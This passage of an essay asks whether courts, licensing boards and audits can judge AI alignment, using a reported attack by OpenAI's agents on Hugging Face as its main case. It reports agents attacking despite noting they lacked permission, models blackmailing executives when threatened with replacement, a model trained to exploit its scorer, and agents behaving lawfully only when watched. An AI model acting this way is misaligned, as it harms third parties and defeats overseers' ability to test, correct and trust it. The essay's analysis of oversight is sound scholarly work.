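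The European Commission is also considering action against OpenAI, and against Anthropic over its own models' attacks on outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers to questions it sent in October. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual sales, but it exempts research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

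Members of the US Congress have proposed changing the rules on AI liability. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Under such a rule, a company in Hugging Face's position might not have to prove what the agents knew or wanted, only what they did and what damage it caused.

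## What the precedents rely on, and what AI systems lack

A law that let Hugging Face recover its losses without proving what OpenAI's agents knew would settle who pays for the break-in, but it would not show how those agents would behave in their next job. The precedents can help with that only if the institutions behind them judge conduct well and AI systems share whatever makes this possible.

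| Case | Question | Main evidence | Known error | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaughan v. Menlove* | Did he take reasonable care? | The hay, the warnings, his replies | Nobody has measured it | Menlove, in damages |
| *DPP v Smith* | What did he intend? | Witnesses, his driving, his own account | In experiments, people identified 40 percent of reckless characters and judged 54 percent of statements correctly | Smith, convicted of murder |
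| Medical licensing | Will she practise safely? | Examinations, supervised work, complaints | 61 percent of disciplined doctors had no bad student record; the system missed Shipman for two decades | The doctor |
| Captain Cook College | What did the company know and intend? | How it enrolled students, and what it changed | Nobody has measured it | Two insolvent companies and two executives |
| Aldrich Ames | Is he a spy? | Polygraphs, then bank records and messages | He passed both polygraphs | Ames, in prison for life |
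| Volkswagen | Do the cars meet the limit? | Laboratory tests, then road tests, emails and engineers | Cars that passed emitted up to 35 times the limit on the road | The company and some of its staff |
| Utah's prescription chatbot | Are its renewals safe? | Doctors' reviews | Doctors agreed with 91 percent of its approvals; nobody knows the rate of rare, dangerous errors | Doctronic, which patients can sue |
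| Waymo | Do its cars drive safely? | 271 million miles of driving | A good record in cities did not reveal the trouble at freeway roadworks | Waymo, now barred from California's freeways |
| OpenAI's agents | What did they do, and what did they know? | Messages, transcripts, the victim's records | The first search missed obvious forgeries | OpenAI, which faces lawsuits |

### Five premises about existing institutions

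Courts and boards reach verdicts without access to minds, but whether outward evidence is enough depends on what they have to decide. It was enough in the case of Menlove's hayrick because his liability didn't depend on what he was thinking. A jury trying Smith today would have to decide what he foresaw, which takes an understanding of people as well as evidence.

Little evidence supports the premise that these verdicts are right often enough. Researchers can estimate error rates for licensing, polygraphs and driverless cars because later events, such as a complaint, an arrest or a crash, reveal some of the mistakes. But they seldom reveal that a jury misread a defendant's intentions, so nobody can say how well juries judge even human intentions, let alone those of an unfamiliar kind of defendant.

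Some judgments about how a person or system tends to behave are justified. A doctor's results on a clinical examination predict a little about their later conduct, and Waymo's record in cities is a good predictor of its driving on similar streets. Both support much narrower conclusions than a finding that a system follows its norms everywhere.

The premise about accountability is the best supported, since in every row of the table a person, or a company run by people, was held accountable or can be. The argument therefore depends on its remaining premise, that AI systems share the features that made these verdicts possible or have workable substitutes for them.

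### A mind like the judge's

Jurors, judges and medical examiners rely on what they know about people in general, whether the case concerns Smith, Captain Cook College or a candidate for a medical licence.

AI systems learn from human writing, so people tend to read their words as they would a person's, but nobody knows whether the reasons behind those words are at all similar. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts built around humans, such as intent and *mens rea*, may not suit AI systems.

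The difference matters much less when a judge only has to rule on an act. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a hypothetical start-up whose agents scrape websites for market research and write glowing forecasts for investors. Whether the agents break the websites' terms, and whether their forecasts are misleading, does not depend on how the law classifies the agents.

### Who turns up to be tested

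A licensing board knows roughly what sort of people apply. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 candidates are unsound, and that a test passes 95 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Then 9,310 sound and 40 unsound candidates pass, so about 0.4 percent of those who pass are unsound. If half the candidates were unsound, the same test would pass 4,750 sound and 1,000 unsound ones, so about 17 percent of those who passed would be unsound.

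Nobody knows which of these populations AI agents resemble. A few companies train the leading models, each model differs from the last, and no later event reliably reveals which ones were aligned. If unsound systems can recognise the test, they may pass it as often as sound ones do, and a pass would then not change the probability that a system is sound.

Testers can measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help in breaking the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the time. But the requests were blatant, and the experiment measured how often models acted well when tested, not the base rate, which would be the share of models with good dispositions.

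### Which agent did it?

Menlove was the same man at trial as when he stacked the hay. Courts seldom have to consider whether a defendant is still the person who acted, because a person has one body and keeps most of his character from year to year.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and uses a cluster of small, free models to examine the router. Three months later the FBI visits the user because some agent had logged on to a defence contractor's network with default passwords. The small models no longer exist, and no company or user claims the copy that approved the connection.

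Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which links an act to the human who should answer for it, from *thick* identity, which picks out the agent that acted as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identity can be enough for a court to award compensation, but a verdict on an agent's disposition needs something closer to thick identity, because the agent must still exist after the verdict.

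OpenAI's agents show how hard it is to decide what a verdict on an AI system should cover. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, yet one agent could veto another's plan, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model far less likely to attack. A verdict on the model alone would therefore be a rather poor guide to conduct. It would have to cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory, and a change to any of them could make the verdict outdated. People also behave differently in a new job, but someone judging them has a fair idea of how much their behavior will change.

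### Number plates for agents

Several proposals would at least solve the thin problem. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the task to registering cars. They suggest binding each agent to a person or company, whose name a trusted intermediary could keep private unless something went wrong. An *agent ID* would label one running copy and link it to any helpers it created. With such labels, the FBI in the story could trace the vanished models to whoever had started them.

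The label could also carry *certificates*, which are checkable statements about the agent. A certificate might cover which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. A business could refuse to deal with agents that lack the right certificate, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites.

Someone must also be able to revoke a certificate. Chan and colleagues point out that a claim about an agent's future behaviour may become less accurate the longer the agent runs, but leave open when to revoke the certificate. OpenAI's findings suggest that a certificate about behaviour should lapse when the agent gets substantially new instructions or tools.

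Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further, arguing that present technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their own scheme would register every agent to an identified person or company, check its acts against machine-readable legal terms as it works, and allow its authority to be withdrawn. They are promoting this scheme, but they list people who stay outside it among its limits, and a criminal with a downloaded model is unlikely to register it.

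Certificates are also only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues recount the case of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Untrustworthy websites had the most to gain from being certified, and the same would be true of untrustworthy agents. An issuer can easily check that an agent can't make payments, but to certify that it will never break a safety rule, the issuer would have to make the same judgment that is in dispute.

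### What an examiner can do to a model

AI systems also offer examiners advantages that courts lack. Smith drove through Woolwich once, but an engineer can put the same agent in the same situation 3,000 times. If it never fails, she can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in that situation is below one in a thousand. She can also change one detail, such as whether the task is possible, and see whether the behaviour changes, whereas a historian can only guess what Smith would have done without the stolen goods in the car.

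People remember past interviews and prepare for the next one, while an engineer can restore a model to an earlier state before each test so that it has no memory of the others. The engineer can also test ten thousand times in an afternoon whether the model will take unguarded money. No employer could do that to a cashier, who would notice or resign, and courts in many countries object when the police lead people into crimes they would not otherwise have committed.

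These are large advantages, and for some questions they make an AI system easier to judge than a person. But they are available only to those who have the model. The investigators of OpenAI's agents had no model to rerun, and other outsiders will have one only if a company cooperates or they have a legal right to demand access.

Repeating tests doesn't help with situations the examiner hasn't thought of, or with a system that recognises all her tests. She could have tested a Volkswagen in the laboratory a thousand times and measured its emissions there very precisely without learning what it emitted on the road.

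### Looking inside

Researchers can record every calculation a model makes, whereas a court can't observe a defendant's thoughts directly. Working out what those calculations mean is harder, and is the aim of *interpretability* research.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best test of whether this helps an examiner. They trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the aim then looked for anything worrying. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data all found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Because Marks and colleagues knew the right answer, they could tell which teams were correct, which is almost never possible after a court trial. But they tested only one model with one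 planted fault, and the training data helped the successful teams a great deal.

Internal evidence can also contradict a model's account of itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. They reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

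In the 2026 experiment on Mythos Preview's awareness of tests, researchers changed one of the model's internal states to see how it affected behaviour, which nobody can determine by watching outputs alone.

Judging a model to be aligned requires showing that nothing inside it would make it deliberately cause harm. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, reports that leading researchers hope one day to prove this for a given harmful act. It also mentions the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a log of everything a system believes and wants. Nobody can yet produce such a proof or log for a leading model. Interpretability can therefore give good grounds for distrusting a model, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is aligned, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

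### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025) is mainly about what the law should require of AI agents. The law currently imposes no duties on them directly. O'Keefe's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) quotes the comparison that telling AIs to follow the law is like telling cows to follow it, because no law applies to either.

O'Keefe and colleagues want to make AI agents *legal actors*. The law would treat an agent's acts as the agent's own and give it duties, without making it a legal person with rights. O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to duties without rights, since small children already have rights with few duties. They acknowledge that the main historical example of people with duties and no rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model. They argue that agents should have duties because an agent can read a law and adjust its conduct. We blame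 the stabber and not the knife, they write, but if a knife could tell that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

In practice, people would bear the burden of building agents that refuse illegal orders. Without such a duty, O'Keefe and colleagues expect some companies and governments to use "AI henchmen", which obey their masters and consider the law only when breaking it might get their masters into trouble. A henchman resembles the "bad man" Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. H. L. A. Hart, by contrast, described people who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct, whether or not they think it morally right. O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers could build agents that at least act like Hart's rule-followers.

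Many laws depend on a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose two ways to apply such laws to AI agents. Courts could infer what an agent knew from what its users told it, its written reasoning or interpretability methods. Alternatively, lawmakers could remove the mental element. Under a fraud law modified this way, an agent would break the law if it made a false statement and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the resulting harm. Britain has taken a similar approach to driverless cars, judging their infractions without considering anyone's mental state.

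O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event will be enough. Victims may not detect the offence or be able to prove what caused their loss, companies may be unable to pay, and governments often have immunity. They point out that the law doesn't rely on fines alone to control companies. A court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors breach their own duties if they deliberately make the company break it. For AI agents in sensitive government jobs, they propose requiring a minimum score on a test of lawfulness before anyone deploys them.

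### Obedience for the examiner's benefit

Hernandez Delgado does not dispute the legal half of this plan. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, yet they have their own tax numbers and assets, and a court can order them to pay. British authorised unit trusts work similarly, and both kinds of fund need a regulator's approval before they can operate. An AI agent could likewise have assets set aside to pay its fines.

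The objection to the test is that an agent might learn that looking lawful gets it approved, and behave lawfully only while someone is watching. Hernandez Delgado calls this *performative compliance*. The main evidence in the critique comes from 2025 experiments at Anthropic, in which researchers put sixteen models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them conflicting goals. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and direct orders not to do so reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

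Those were contrived situations and older models, and better evidence has appeared since. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents noted that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and attacked it anyway. In a small later experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that someone was measuring its behaviour. These results show that an agent can state a rule correctly and still break it, so a test of legal knowledge would prove little. Neither result shows that an agent trained to obey the law would only pretend to.

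This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a rule that only law-following agents may be deployed requires a way to identify them. Hernandez Delgado recommends a benchmark designed to provoke violations over long and varied tasks, retesting after every important change, and monitoring backed by the power to withdraw approval. An agent might recognise the benchmark too, so the monitoring matters more. Hernandez Delgado observes that legal systems already work this way with people, since they rely on most citizens to obey the law but still include a police force.

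### Punishing something that may not mind

Fines and prison deter people partly because nearly everyone wants money and freedom. Arbel and colleagues think that the law will have to deter AI agents directly as well. They write that it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The employee knew the plan and could have stopped without losing anything, while the company might have had no warning.

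They argue that a sanction can deter an AI agent without hurting it, as long as the sanction interferes with the agent's goals. Almost any goal requires money and computing power. They therefore propose the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AIs run. The AI manager would hold a digital certificate, and no act would count as the company's without it. If the company broke the law, it would lose resources that its managers needed, so they would have reason to obey and to keep badly behaved agents away from the certificate. Companies that chose their agents carelessly would eventually go bankrupt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) notes that in May Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents.

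The scheme could work for agents with stable, long-term projects. It would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were trying to finish a single exercise and would have stopped running before a court fined anyone. Bankruptcy is also a slow way to remove a dangerous agent.

Even in a successful A-corp, managers would act like Holmes's bad man, obeying when they expected the penalty to outweigh the gain. Baum and colleagues describe the same weakness in training that relies on penalties. Sanctions can usefully make such an agent safe to deal with while enforcement is good, but they don't make it aligned.

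Some sanctions work whether or not the agent cares about them. A court can strike off a doctor to protect her patients, and OpenAI could take its research model out of use. Developers can also retrain a model, although they then have to find out what else the retraining changed. People have more power to stop and alter an AI system than they have over any human, but much less assurance that the threat of doing so will influence it beforehand.

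### When nobody fits the blame

We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they could control what it did. But in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience, neither of them may be able to predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills prisoners on its own initiative, it seems wrong to punish the programmer, the commander or the weapon, and Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

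When an unpredictable machine causes harm, the usual answer is that whoever chose to release it is responsible. A zookeeper who lets a tiger into a playground can't plead that nobody could have known which child it would attack. This reasoning works when the danger was obvious and the precautions were poor, but not when a careful developer took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something terrible. Insurance or strict liability can then compensate the victims, though they may still feel that someone should be blamed. John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this feeling could lead people to pick a scapegoat.

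A second, more practical gap is that an AI agent can act without a human officeholder whom a court could find, question and replace. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers. Each of them acted through such officeholders. Gervais and Nay want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals, which works only if someone can identify them. Registration would help with that, but not with Matthias's problem, where everyone knows who built the machine.

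Neither gap is obvious in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents, and its staff had seen warning signs. California has sued the company, alleging unfair business practices and the creation of a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The per-violation penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a great many violations.

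The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI refused to give the investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the allegations are true, anyone who judged OpenAI's models by the published incidents knew of only about a third of those it had reported to the state.

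O'Keefe and colleagues deny that giving agents duties would let companies escape responsibility. They think it more accurately describes what developers do, which is to create a new kind of actor and set it to work. That seems right about developers who know their agents break rules. A company could still try to blame its agent, so a law that creates such duties should explicitly preserve everyone else's.

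### Time to correct a mistake

Courts and regulators can tolerate errors because most of them are small, such as a wrong negligence verdict or a single car crash. Even Shipman's murders took place over many years, so several people had the chance to notice.

The attack on Hugging Face was also small enough to correct. KQED reports that the company shut down the intrusion on its own, and Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. The company's defences did a good deal to limit the damage, and a less careful victim could have fared much worse.

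A firm can keep many of an agent's mistakes small by limiting what the agent may spend, delaying its payments for a day, and keeping the means to undo its changes, which Chan and colleagues call *rollbacks*. A rollback can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a leak. If an agent could disable a power grid, supervisors would need to judge it correctly before its first failure, and no precedent shows how to do that.

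### What is left of the impossibility claim

The precedents answer the argument from behaviour in its simplest form. Arvan's point that endlessly many rules fit any set of observations is just as true of doctors, yet boards still license doctors sensibly. Santos-Grueiro's version is harder to answer, because it concerns systems that can tell when someone is testing them, and Baum and colleagues explain why training might produce such systems. The precedents only weaken that version. Ames and Volkswagen both fooled their examiners, and investigators caught them with evidence from outside the tests, but only after years of harm. Random checks of an agent's real work can shorten the delay, and reruns and internal evidence can help catch what those checks miss. None of these methods can show how the agent will behave in situations that have never arisen.

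The precedents don't address the argument from computation, because no court or licensing board has ever tried to prove anything in Agarwal's sense. They show that people manage without proof in many serious matters. Whether people can do so with AI systems depends on how bad the rare failures would be, an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the precedents can settle.

The complaint that "aligned" has no settled meaning is the weakest. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning either, yet juries have applied it for nearly two centuries. Existing law could also supply much of the meaning of "aligned". Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, gives the example of asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. Agency law implies that it should serve the customer and ignore any commission its developer might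 earn, and criminal law forbids it to hack the booking system for a better rate. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts can settle disagreements about what a law means, whereas nobody has the authority to settle an ethical dispute. Hernandez Delgado objects that an agent could obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and that understanding the purpose takes the same contested moral judgment that the law was supposed to replace. So the precedents answer the complaint for fairly definite duties, such as getting two signatures on a large payment, but not for a claim that a system shares human values.

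The last argument is that a moral judgment has to assess an agent's reasons. The precedents show that courts can judge acts without doing so, because a court can find that a car ran a red light or a chatbot misled a customer without asking why. But they don show that courts can assign blame that way. When courts blame people, they infer their reasons from a lifetime of experience with other people, and when they blame companies, they can usually find people inside them who had reasons. If an AI agent writes that it should continue because its peers are doing it, a judge has no comparable experience for deciding whether that was the reason.
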